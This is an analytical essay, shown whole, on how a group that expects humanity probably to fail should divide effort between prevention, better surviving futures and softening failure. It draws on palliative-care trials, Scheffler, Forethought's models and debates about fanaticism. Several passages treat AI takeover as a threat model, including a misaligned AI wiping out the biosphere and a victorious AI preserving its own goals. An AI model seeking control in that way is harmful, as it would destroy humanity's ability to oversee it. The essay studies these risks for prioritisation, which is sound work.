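| Result | Standard care | With early palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression after 12 weeks | 38% | 16% |
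| Aggressive treatment near death | 54% | 33% |
| Median survival | 8.9 months | 11.6 months |

The patients who received early palliative care also reported a better quality of life. A later analysis found that they were more likely to understand that their cancer was incurable, and learning this with support had not shortened their lives.

The longer survival may have been partly luck. In 2016, Dio Kavalieratos and colleagues combined 43 trials of palliative care, with 12,731 patients, and found better quality of life and fewer symptoms but no clear effect on survival. A 2017 Cochrane review of seven trials in advanced cancer found small gains in quality of life and also no clear effect on survival. So the evidence suggests that palliative care doesn't compete with treatment, but not that it reliably prolongs life.

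The trials offer the sustainability movement only one encouraging finding, that people can face a grim prognosis and receive comfort without abandoning treatment. But in Temel's trial a second team provided the extra care, while the oncologists carried on as before. A climate group that moves half its staff from campaigning to grief workshops has fewer people working on prevention. Some projects avoid this conflict, such as restoring a wetland that both stores carbon and protects a town from floods. Bendell's farm in Bali may have had other merits, but it did little to cut the world's emissions.

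### How well a last generation could live

After a collapse there would still be children, and people could plant trees for them. Samuel Scheffler considers a case in which nobody comes after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he supposes you know that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You would lose nothing in your own lifetime except the knowledge that others will live on. Scheffler calls their survival "the afterlife". He expects that most people would still be deeply distressed and lose interest in much of what they do.

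Some of that distress would be for friends and relatives who die early in the disaster. To rule this out, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no child has been born for a quarter of a century, but nobody's life is cut short. He thinks apathy and despair would still be widespread. There would be little point in starting research on a cancer cure that might take fifty years. Less obviously, historians and composers might not see the point of adding to a long tradition that was about to end.

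We all know that we will die, and most of us still find our activities worthwhile. Scheffler concludes that if we could not find them worthwhile knowing that humanity was about to end, then in this respect the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. This reason for wanting humanity to continue does not depend on adding up happy lives. It also suggests that a peaceful last generation might live much less well than its health and wealth would suggest.

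Two philosophers who replied in the same book doubted that things would be so bad. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people value many things for their own sake, such as music and friendship, and could go on enjoying them. Scheffler accepted that some pleasures would survive and that people would still want relief from pain, but doubted that these would be enough for a full life. Susan Wolf suggested that people might find meaning in comforting and caring for one another. She also noted that humanity will eventually die out anyway. If that doesn't make our lives pointless now, perhaps people would be wrong to despair when the end was near.

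Mark Johnston raised a related objection in his review *Is Life a Ponzi Scheme?* If each generation's activities get their value from the next generation, the last generation's activities would have no value, and the same seems to follow for every earlier generation. The best answer is that only part of the value depends on successors. A nurse who relieves someone's pain has done something worthwhile even if both belong to the last generation.

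Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction about how people would behave, and there is little direct evidence. Grist cites a study in which one in three Americans thought the world would end in their lifetime. Most of them presumably still go to work and make plans. But some may expect a religious end followed by something better, and others may not believe it the way they believe winter is coming. Terminally ill patients often find their last months meaningful, but they usually have people to leave behind.

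Bendell's questions would change in a world without children. People could still make peace and give up whatever was doing harm, but restoring a forest would mainly benefit animals, and keeping a language or craft alive would matter only to those who already had it. Bendell told Grist that his partner wants to start a family, while he wonders what his children might say about his choice to bring them into a world facing collapse. A couple who expected everyone to die in thirty years would have to ask whether thirty good years would be enough for a child, while a couple who expect collapse have to ask whether a child could have a good life in hard times, as many children have.

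A last generation would also have unusual duties to its own youngest members. If births stopped today, everyone alive in seventy years would be at least 70, and soon afterwards nobody would be fit enough to run a hospital, repair a power station or nurse the dying. The people born last would suffer most, through no fault of their own. Older people would therefore owe it to them to spend less on themselves and more on machines that could provide care, on stores of food and medicine, and on closing down reactors and dams while somebody still knew how. They would also owe the youngest a serious search for a cure. These projects would take decades and would benefit people who are already alive.

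## How to divide effort between survival and failure

A last generation would have to decide how much to spend on looking for a cure and how much on caring for the people left if nobody found one. The research group that puts the chance of survival at 5% faces a similar choice about its one extra project. The expected value is EV = p·S + (1 − p)·F, where p is the chance that humanity survives, S is the value of the futures in which it does, and F is the value of the futures in which it doesn't. The project could raise p, S or F.

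### What one more project gains

A survival project shifts the log-odds by some small amount δ. Multiplying δ by p(1 − p), the slope that converts log-odds into probability, gives the gain in the chance of survival, and that gain is worth S − F per unit. Other projects add ΔS to S or ΔF to F. The first of these additions matters only if humanity survives, and the other only if it doesn't. The expected gains are therefore:

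- p(1 − p)·δ·(S − F) for making survival more likely
- p·ΔS for improving the futures in which humanity survives
- (1 − p)·ΔF for improving failure

Suppose S is 100 and F is 0. The survival project raises the natural log of the odds of survival by δ = 0.01, which raises the odds by about 1%. The other projects add 0.1 to S or to F.

| Chance of survival | Making survival likelier | Improving surviving futures | Improving failure |
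|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Survival work is most valuable when the chance of survival is 50%. It beats failure work when p·δ·(S − F) is greater than ΔF, which on these inputs means a chance of survival above 10%. It beats work on surviving futures when the chance is below 90%. As the chance of survival drops from 10% to 1%, the value of failure work rises by only a tenth, while the value of survival work falls by nearly nine-tenths. So when survival is unlikely, failure work comes out ahead mainly because the alternatives become less valuable.

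All these inputs are invented. Nobody knows how much a year spent making AIs less spiteful would add to F, or how much a year of campaigning for a treaty would change the odds of survival. If the failure project added only 0.01 to F, the crossover would be at 1% survival, and the group at 5% should stay with prevention. Real choices therefore depend on tractability, which is how much a given amount of work achieves.

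They also depend on how bad failure is. If F were −20, the survival project would gain 0.057 at 5% survival instead of 0.048, because the failure it prevents would be worse. If F were 25, Paul Christiano's loose guess for a future run by unaligned AIs, the project would gain 0.036.

The table compares single projects, but a field has to divide its people among several kinds of work, and each kind gets harder to improve as more people join. Suppose each entry is the gain from enlarging that kind of work by the same percentage, however many people already do it. The best division is then proportional to the entries. If p is the chance of survival, the share working on failure, among people working on either survival or failure, should be 0.1/(0.1 + p). That is a tenth when p is 90%, a sixth at 50% and two-thirds at 5%. Very few people work on failure now, so on these inputs even an optimist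 might want the next person to work on it.

### The case for better futures

The table gives little reason to work on S except when survival is very likely. But it assumes that a project can add only 0.1 to S, and there may be room to add far more. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series, William MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century but that the average surviving future is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. At 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a factor of 1.25. Making every surviving future as good as feasible would raise it to 80%, a factor of ten, or more if the average is below 10%.

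If the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future achieves 10% of the best possible value, guaranteeing survival would raise expected value by 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Improving the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. For someone who puts the chance of survival at 10%, the two problems are equally large, and at 5% the risk to survival is about twice as large.

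MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, estimates that work on flourishing has about 100 times the scale of work on survival, is 10 to 100 times as neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures put flourishing well ahead, but he concludes only that the two are at least comparable. He is least certain about tractability. A foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpiles of protective equipment on its own, but rights for AIs or rules for dividing distant star systems would probably need new laws, perhaps international ones. However, preventing an AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, until people did the early research and founded organisations to continue it.

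He expects survival to become less neglected as the dangers become clearer. The US government usually values a life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people respond to danger so sensibly. Ageing has killed nearly everyone who didn't die of something else, yet people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to stop it. If Shah is right, survival may stay neglected even when everybody can see the risk.

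MacAskill also thinks that survival work saves worse futures than people expect. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as the best feasible one, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a future only 1% as good. Because most catastrophes happen in the badly run world, someone who prevents one is 95% likely to be there. The future they save is on average 1.9% as good as the best feasible one, not the 10% they might have expected from averaging the two worlds equally.

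This correction matters much less when the risk is high in both worlds. If the two risks were 98% and 92%, preventing a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which world we were in, and the future saved would be worth 9.7%. The group that puts survival at 5% can mostly ignore the effect unless it thinks only a well-run world has any real chance of surviving.

### When a safer future is a worse one

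Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, treats changes in S as unimportant. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example where this leads to the wrong choice. Small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted.

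With S at 100, the world government lowers expected value from 99 to 95. The higher chance of survival adds 1, and the lower value of surviving subtracts 5. Someone following Maxipok would count only the gain of 1 and so choose the world government.

The same trade-off is more attractive when survival is less likely. Giving up 5% of the future's value is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 5.3% of its present level. That is impossible if the chance is already 99%, but if it is 5%, an increase to 5.3% is enough. Maxipok is therefore a better guide for people who think survival is unlikely than for those who think it is likely, at least in choices between raising p and raising S.

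Even optimists could safely follow maxipok if all surviving futures were about equally good, as the premise that Forethought calls Dichotomy implies. Bostrom suggested that they might be, because any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible course. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Great wealth might help, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than moral ones, so even a weak wish to do good could end up directing most spending. But people who owned whole galaxies might also use their wealth to collect stars or build endless temples to a favourite god.

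Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling and many happy futures would be close to it. Most people would not swap a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But badness seems to have no such limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy solar system comes close to the ceiling, a tiny chance that someone will fill all those systems with misery is enough to make human survival bad on average, and an argument meant to support Maxipok would support extinction instead.

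The best use of resources might instead be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every other future nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this. Some people report moments of joy worth years of ordinary life, but few would trade ten years as good as their own best moments for three days of the best possible experience. Even if the claim is true, different groups may divide up the universe, and the future's value would then depend on how much of the universe went to the groups that used it best.

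The same reasoning applies to failure. A takeover that left a tenth of the accessible universe to something worthwhile would fall between the two clusters, and people might be able to influence whether that share was a tenth or a twentieth. MacAskill says in a footnote that some people should try to improve the futures in which humans lose control this century.

### Improving the future when survival is unlikely

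Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely could still prefer to work on flourishing if the best futures were far better than the average surviving one. If the chance of survival were 1%, guaranteeing survival would multiply expected value by 100. If the average surviving future were only 0.2% as good as the best feasible one, raising it to that level would multiply expected value by 500. But nobody can perfect the future, and low odds of survival make it harder to find even small improvements that would help.

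Most worlds where humanity survives look roughly as we expect if survival is likely, but if it is unlikely, something surprising has probably happened in them. Present economic and political trends are a poor guide to these surprising worlds, where a small group might have used AI to seize power, terrorists might have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation might have collapsed before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

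Even moral beliefs can change when someone assumes survival. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that humans are special in some deep way. If they are, she thinks there is a 10% chance that animals have as much moral weight as humans, and a 10% chance that anyone can build machines as intelligent as humans. If humans are not special, she puts these chances at 80% and 90%. Overall, she thinks there is a 59% chance that animals have as much moral weight as humans.

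She also thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if such machines are possible and a 90% chance if they aren't. Survival would therefore be evidence that the machines are impossible. Their impossibility would suggest that humans are special, which would count against equal weight for animals. Assuming humanity survives, her probability of equal weight drops from 59% to 34%, and a project to protect animals in the long run looks little more than half as valuable, even though she has learned nothing about animals themselves. The effect disappears for anyone who is already sure that such machines are possible, or who sees no connection between machine intelligence and the moral weight of animals.

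Surviving worlds also differ more from one another when survival is unlikely, because many different surprises could lead to survival. Suppose a project moves power from AI companies to governments. If humanity survives because governments heed early warnings and act with unusual wisdom, the project probably improves the future. If humanity survives because those governments blunder into a nuclear war that halts AI development, the project has given more power to the wrong people. People who disagree about which of these worlds is more likely will disagree about whether to support the project.

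The event that saves humanity may also undo earlier work. Someone who thinks present policies lead to extinction should expect humanity to survive only if something disrupts those policies. That disruption could be a coup or a war, and a law on the treatment of digital minds might not outlast it.

Low odds don't always have these effects. If survival depended only on one training run starting from lucky random settings, the surviving worlds would be ordinary apart from that luck. People who see only one realistic way to survive can also plan for it. For example, someone who thinks only an international treaty can prevent disaster could work on making the treaty's institutions fair and easy to correct. That work would help in most of the surviving worlds they expect, and a fairer treaty might also attract more signatories.

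Work on failure has an advantage for pessimists, because they expect the worlds in which humanity fails, and present trends are a better guide to the worlds they expect. An optimist who works on failure has to plan for worlds they don't expect. But an AI takeover would be a huge disruption even if people expected it, and it could undo earlier efforts as thoroughly as a war. Only changes that last through the takeover, such as changes to the AI's character, would still matter afterwards.

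### Whether the outcome is already settled

Two outcomes can be equally likely without being equally easy to influence. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a city council that has an even chance of passing a bill. If the members are undecided, lobbying them might help. If they will follow a mayor who has already made up her mind, lobbying them probably won't help, even though nobody outside knows what she has decided.

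The paper's model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of an outcome by the same amount α whatever the true probability p is. If p̄ is the average of someone's estimates of p, the expected gain in probability is

α·[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)],

where Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely the estimates are spread. Uncertainty about p therefore always lowers the expected gain. With undecided members, the bracket is 0.25. If the mayor's decision has already made the chance of passing either 2% or 98%, it is about 0.02, so lobbying achieves less than a tenth as much.

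Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* applies this to flourishing, which it defines as the chance of a mostly great future if humanity survives. We know so little about what such a future requires that it could be almost impossible or almost guaranteed. The paper's best guess puts most of the probability on a chance close to zero, with some in the middle and a small rise near one. This uncertainty makes the chance of flourishing about 60% harder to move than if we knew the true figure. In simpler terms, the newsletter version says that work on flourishing looks about half as promising as before.

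The correction for survival is smaller because people know more about survival. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, but a world where technology mostly stopped advancing could survive easily. After both corrections, survival work looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before.

How much that matters depends on where the comparison started. If people have equal control over the log-odds of survival and flourishing, the gains from the two kinds of work are in the ratio (1 − p) to (1 − f), where f is the chance of flourishing. At 80% survival and 10% flourishing, flourishing work is 4.5 times as valuable, and halving its promise still leaves it ahead. At 5% survival, the two are almost equal at first, and the correction puts survival ahead by about two to one. (The table at the start made flourishing look much weaker at 5% because it assumed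 that a project adds 0.1 to S. In this model, a 1% rise in the odds of flourishing adds about 0.9.)

These results depend on guesses about the shape of people's uncertainty and on the assumption that effort shifts the log-odds equally in hopeful and hopeless worlds. Forethought itself says a twofold change feels small when so much else is unknown.

The model also extends to failure work. Suppose the research group's 5% chance of survival is an average of two possibilities, a 90% chance that the odds of survival are 0.1% and a 10% chance that they are 49.1%. The gain from the survival project in the first table then drops from 0.048 to 0.026. The gain from the failure project stays at 0.095, because it depends only on the average chance of failure. Uncertainty about the odds therefore favours failure work, unless people can't change what a failure will be like. For example, ΔF is close to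 zero if every powerful AI ends up with the same character however people train it.

Forethought draws two rules of thumb from the model. The first is to prefer problems whose difficulty you know. The second is that someone working on one of several factors that multiply should act as if the others will turn out well, so someone working on flourishing should choose projects suited to worlds where survival is likely. The second rule reverses for work on improving the outcome if humanity fails to survive. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% in an easy world and 99% in a hard one, and the two worlds are equally likely. A project that improves the outcome of failure in the hard world is worth about ten times as much as one that makes the same improvement in the easy world.

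### The 2025 debate

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether the next person or grant would do more good by making extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) defined "we" as intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines.

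That definition confused the vote. William Kiely pointed out that an AI killing every human would not count as extinction if the AI survived. He ignored the definition and voted for work to prevent extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted the other way, because he expected intelligence of some kind to survive most AI catastrophes. People who wanted to prevent an AI takeover could therefore vote for either side. Toby Tremlett, who ran the event, considered counting a takeover by AI without moral value as extinction, but Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question.

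The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture, with no written tally. The comments are more useful than the vote, since the voters had chosen to take part and disagreed about what the question meant. Many people who favoured extinction work thought improving the future was important but doubted anyone could do it reliably. Tremlett was reluctant to shape the future by today's values, since visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Some who favoured improving the future thought it might be bad. John Salter expected it to be worse than nothing on average, so that preventing extinction would preserve something harmful. When Greg Colbourn asked why he didn't then try to make extinction more likely, Salter answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing.

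Some of the disagreement was about the odds of extinction. In a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill gave a 1 to 5% chance that Earth's intelligent life would pass a point of no return towards extinction this century. Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk of a misaligned AI wiping out the biosphere at about 90% unless governments enforced a worldwide moratorium. He also doubted that AI successors would matter morally, so he did not count their survival as ours.

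The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different problem for work on flourishing, which is that changes to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and whoever first settled a star system might be able to defend it forever. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in. A failure could also be permanent, since an AI that had taken over could preserve its own goals. This is one reason to care what those goals are.

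The forum user jackva thought the debate was a mistake. He argued that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that weighing extinction against other losses in public could alienate people whose support the movement needs. He was right that the vote could not settle much, but people who fund research still have to make the comparison, publicly or privately.

### When backup plans do harm

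The gain from failure work in the first table assumes that it leaves the chance of survival unchanged. If a backup plan also lowers the log-odds of survival by a small amount ε, its net gain is about

(1 − p)·[ΔF − p·ε·(S − F)].

Suppose survival is worth 100 (S), failure is worth 0 (F), and a backup plan would make failure better by 0.1 (ΔF). If the chance of survival is 5%, the plan breaks even when it lowers the odds of survival by 2%. If the chance is 50%, it breaks even when it lowers the odds by only 0.2%. An optimist should therefore worry much more than a pessimist about backup plans that interfere with prevention.

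Work on backup plans can take people away from prevention, but only if they would otherwise have worked on it. A researcher who cares mainly about suffering might otherwise have worked on animal welfare. Backup plans might also make people more willing to accept risks, as insurance can make people careless. How likely this is depends on the plan. An AI company's staff would get little personal comfort from knowing that a misaligned AI would treat simulated minds kindly after killing everyone, but a credible promise that it would let humans live in luxury could make racing ahead much more tempting.

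The risk of a near miss can also make a backup plan harmful on average. A project with a 90% chance of adding 1 to F and a 10% chance of subtracting 10 lowers F by an average of 0.1, so people need good evidence about rare outcomes as well as likely ones. Work on flourishing can also backfire. MacAskill has argued for considering legal rights for digital minds, but Ben West noted in the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that vast numbers of digital voters could leave humans with almost no power. West thought preventing extinction was often among the safest options.

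Announcing that humanity will fail can do harm even if the project behind the announcement is sound. Governments are more likely to restrain their own AI companies if they expect other governments to do the same, so a widespread belief that no treaty is possible could prevent one. Suppose an announcement lowers the group's odds of survival by a tenth. The chance of survival then falls from 5% to about 4.5%, and expected value falls by about 0.48, as much as five of the failure projects in the table would gain. But people can prepare for failure without announcing it. Being candid about the odds may also persuade people to act, so whether speaking out lowers the odds depends on how the audience responds.

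These conflicts matter less for projects that serve both aims. MacAskill suggests looking for AI goals that would lead to a good future even if alignment failed and the AI took control. If alignment succeeded, the same goals should lead to what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can work towards the best futures, whatever those turn out to be. Finding such goals may be very difficult, because an AI whose alignment failed might not adopt them.

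At a 5% chance of survival, on the table's inputs, a project that serves both aims is the best choice only if it does at least two-thirds as well at each aim as a specialised project would. Such a joint project is more attractive to a group whose members disagree about the chance of survival. Suppose one member puts that chance at 50%, another puts it at 1%, and a joint project does 70% as well as the specialised ones at each aim. The optimist would think the joint project 84% as good as the survival project, and the pessimist would think it 77% as good as the failure project. Choosing between the specialised projects would divide them more, because the optimist would think the failure project a fifth as good as the survival project, and the pessimist would think the survival project a tenth as good as the failure project.

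## Reasons to act when success is unlikely

A member of the research group who campaigns for a treaty when the chance of survival is 5% should expect to fail. Even if she has worked out that the campaign is her best project, she may wonder why she should work on any project at all. People in her position usually give one of four reasons: the effort might achieve something enormous, it might succeed together with other people's efforts, they might owe it to somebody, or they might have grounds for hope. Some of these reasons weaken much faster than others as the odds get worse, and not all of them favour survival over a good ending.

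### A small chance of a great good

The argument from expected value has three premises:

1. One option is better than another if it has the higher expected value.
2. Human survival would be worth far more than anything else she could achieve with the same effort.
3. Her effort would raise the chance of survival by more than a negligible amount.

The usual objection is to the last premise, because one more project seems to change almost nothing if humanity is almost certainly doomed. But people who say this often plan around only their most likely estimate of the chance of survival. Suppose one of them is 90% sure that the chance is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 30%. Suppose also that a very successful campaign would double the chance in either case.

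| | Grim case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
| How likely she thinks it is | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of survival now | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance after one doubling of the odds | 0.2% | 46.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of her expected gain | 0.09 | 1.6 |

Her expected gain is about 1.7 percentage points, and about 95% of it comes from the hopeful case. If she had planned around the grim figure alone, she would have expected a gain of only 0.1. (As in Forethought's model, doubt still lowers the gain, which would be 2.9 points if she knew that the chance was 3.1%, the average of her two cases.)

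Working mainly for the sake of the hopeful case differs from pretending that it is true. She gives that case one chance in ten, so she counts its gain at a tenth of its size. Someone who pretends that survival stands at 30% counts all 16 points, which is the kind of comfortable improbability Yudkowsky warned against. The difference matters when a plan has drawbacks. Suppose the campaign would also take people away from work on failure, lowering F by 2 on the scale where survival is worth 100. Failure remains about 95% likely, so she should expect to lose 1.9 and gain 1.7, and should not go ahead. The pretender would expect a net gain of 15.

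She also needs a reason for her doubt. If the evidence made her 99.9% sure of the grim figure, the expected gain would drop to about 0.12 points, and reminding herself that anything is possible would not raise it.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A more worrying objection is that the argument seems to justify any gamble with a big enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by a thousandth of its current value. Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working,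 and you die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing gambles with small chances of very large prizes has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless view, you should give up any certain good for a chance at a large enough prize, however small the chance. On a timid view, you may sometimes refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, however large that prize is. The third kind of view denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

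Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better. He replies to people who find this absurd that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors, for instance, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

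Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid views have strange results. The simplest one puts a ceiling on how good the world can be, so the value of helping people here depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might then do almost no good because things went very well in distant galaxies long ago.

Ordinary risk aversion does not prevent recklessness either. Pettigrew's risk-averse chooser gives a chance of one in a million a weight of only one in a billion. This chooser needs a prize a thousand times larger than a risk-neutral chooser would, but still takes the gamble if the prize is large enough.

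Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Russell (2021) finds neither Wilkinson's argument from remote events nor Beckstead and Thomas's argument persuasive in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. Barrett (2024) defends the common-sense view that some chances are too small to justify giving up a sure good in *In Defence of Moderation*. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can hold that view in full generality without rejecting at least one of three very plausible principles, such as the principle that any outcome could be better or worse.

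### Where the problem begins

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some proposed cut-offs. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk sensible people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher, chose 1 in 2 quadrillion.

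The case for an effort depends on the chance that it makes the difference between survival and failure, which can be tiny even when the chance of survival is not. For example, a project might raise the odds of survival by only 1%.

| Effort | Chance that it makes the difference | Whose cut-off it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| The project, at 5% survival | 1 in 2,100 | Nobody's |
| The project, for the campaigner who is unsure between 0.1% and 30% | 1 in 4,600 | Nobody's |
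| The project, at a known 0.1% survival | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's |
| A $10,000 share of a billion-dollar programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| Wilkinson's research donation | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | All three |

By Buffon's strict standard, the problem begins when a project of this size faces a known chance of survival of about 1%. That standard looks too strict, because people wear seatbelts even though the chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is far below 1 in 10,000. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) points out that it is hard to find a view that would rule out mainstream work on the long-term future without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to still put such work first if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

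Well before that point, people can no longer say what the chance is. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues in *An epistemic defense of rounding down* that our evidence is usually too coarse to give a very improbable outcome a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The evidence may also be too coarse to show whether an effort helps. Suppose a donor can say only that her gift has between one and three chances in ten billion of saving humanity, and between zero and four of dooming it, so its expected value might be positive or negative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some philosophers conclude that in such a case there is no fact about what she ought to do, and others that she may either give or not. On both views she has no duty to give, however much is at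 stake.

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests an answer with no sharp cut-off. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or costing one. On its own, it does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. But nobody knows how much good and bad the rest of the universe contains, and the result of the gamble adds to that unknown total. If the uncertainty is wide enough, taking the gamble slightly raises the chance that the total reaches any given level, which gives even a cautious person a reason to take it.

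A tiny chance of an enormous prize dominates only if the background uncertainty is much wider still. So the case for following expected value is strong for ordinary risks and weakens gradually as the chances shrink. This seems the most reasonable position. A team with a 1 in 2,100 chance of success can rely on expected value, while a donor with a 1 in 10 billion chance needs a further reason to act.

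### When many people have to try

Another reason is that the donor is acting with many others. Together they may have a substantial chance of success, and since their programme consists only of their separate efforts, they can't all be right to think their own effort useless. Yet each can object that the programme's outcome will be the same without her.

An example shows when this objection is sound. Suppose a parliament will debate a treaty only if at least 10,000 people join a campaign, and the debate would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the debate would save 80 million lives on average. One more person makes the difference only if exactly 9,999 others join. Suppose her forecast of how many others will join is typically off by 500 (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500).

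| Others she expects to join | Chance that she makes the difference | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 64,000 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 8,700 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 3.7 million | 22 |
| 5,000 | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | Practically none |

At 8,000, the campaign will almost certainly fail, but joining it still saves 22 lives on average, which is very good for an afternoon's work. The objection is correct at 5,000, and also at 15,000, when the campaign will succeed without her and she should spend the afternoon on something else.

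The figure for 5,000 assumes she trusts her forecast, but forecasts of political movements are often badly wrong. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that hers is worthless, in which case any number of others up to 20,000 is equally likely, her chance of making the difference rises to 1 in 200,000. That is worth 400 lives. As with the odds of survival, most of the value comes from the possibility that she is mistaken.

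Many harms have no clear threshold. In *Climate Change*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon responds to people who know that emissions cause warming but think that cutting their own would make no difference. She uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches. He feels nothing when they are all off and is in agony when they are all on, but no single switch seems to change how he feels. Kagan replies that at least one must, because if the victim says "no" when asked at the start whether he is in pain and "yes" at the end, some switch must have changed his answer. McKinnon concludes that some individual emissions must make climate change worse, and that yours might be among them.

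Averages give a better argument for doing something than possibility alone, since something can be possible without being worth doing. If the thousand switches together cause agony and you cannot tell which ones matter, flipping one causes on average a thousandth of the total harm. The average harm from a household's emissions is small but not zero, and you can compare it with the burden of avoiding it.

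Kosonen answers people who ignore tiny probabilities with an example of a joint effort. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and there are 100,000 defence systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting it and a small cost to fire. Operators who ignored chances that small, as Buffon's rule recommends, would never fire, and the asteroid would hit. If they all fired, they would have a 99.3% chance of stopping it. So anyone who ignores small chances has to make an exception for joint efforts. They can then no longer dismiss work on existential risk on the grounds that one person's contribution is too small, because everyone working on it together may well make a difference.

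This reply assumes that the defence systems miss for unrelated reasons. If they all used the same faulty guidance software, 100,000 attempts would be little better than one. Survival work partly has the same problem. If nobody can align a superintelligent AI with present methods, thousands of researchers using those methods will all fail. Adding people raises the joint chance of success most when they try different things, or when the obstacle is a shortage of people.

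### What we may owe whatever the odds

Lifeboat crews put to sea for ships that have probably sunk already. If asked why, they might say that they owe it to the people on board. An argument from duty can run as follows:

1. Some duties require a serious attempt, not success.
2. We owe such an attempt to people in great danger, including children who cannot protect themselves.
3. Low odds do not cancel the duty, as long as success is possible and the attempt doesn't cost too much.

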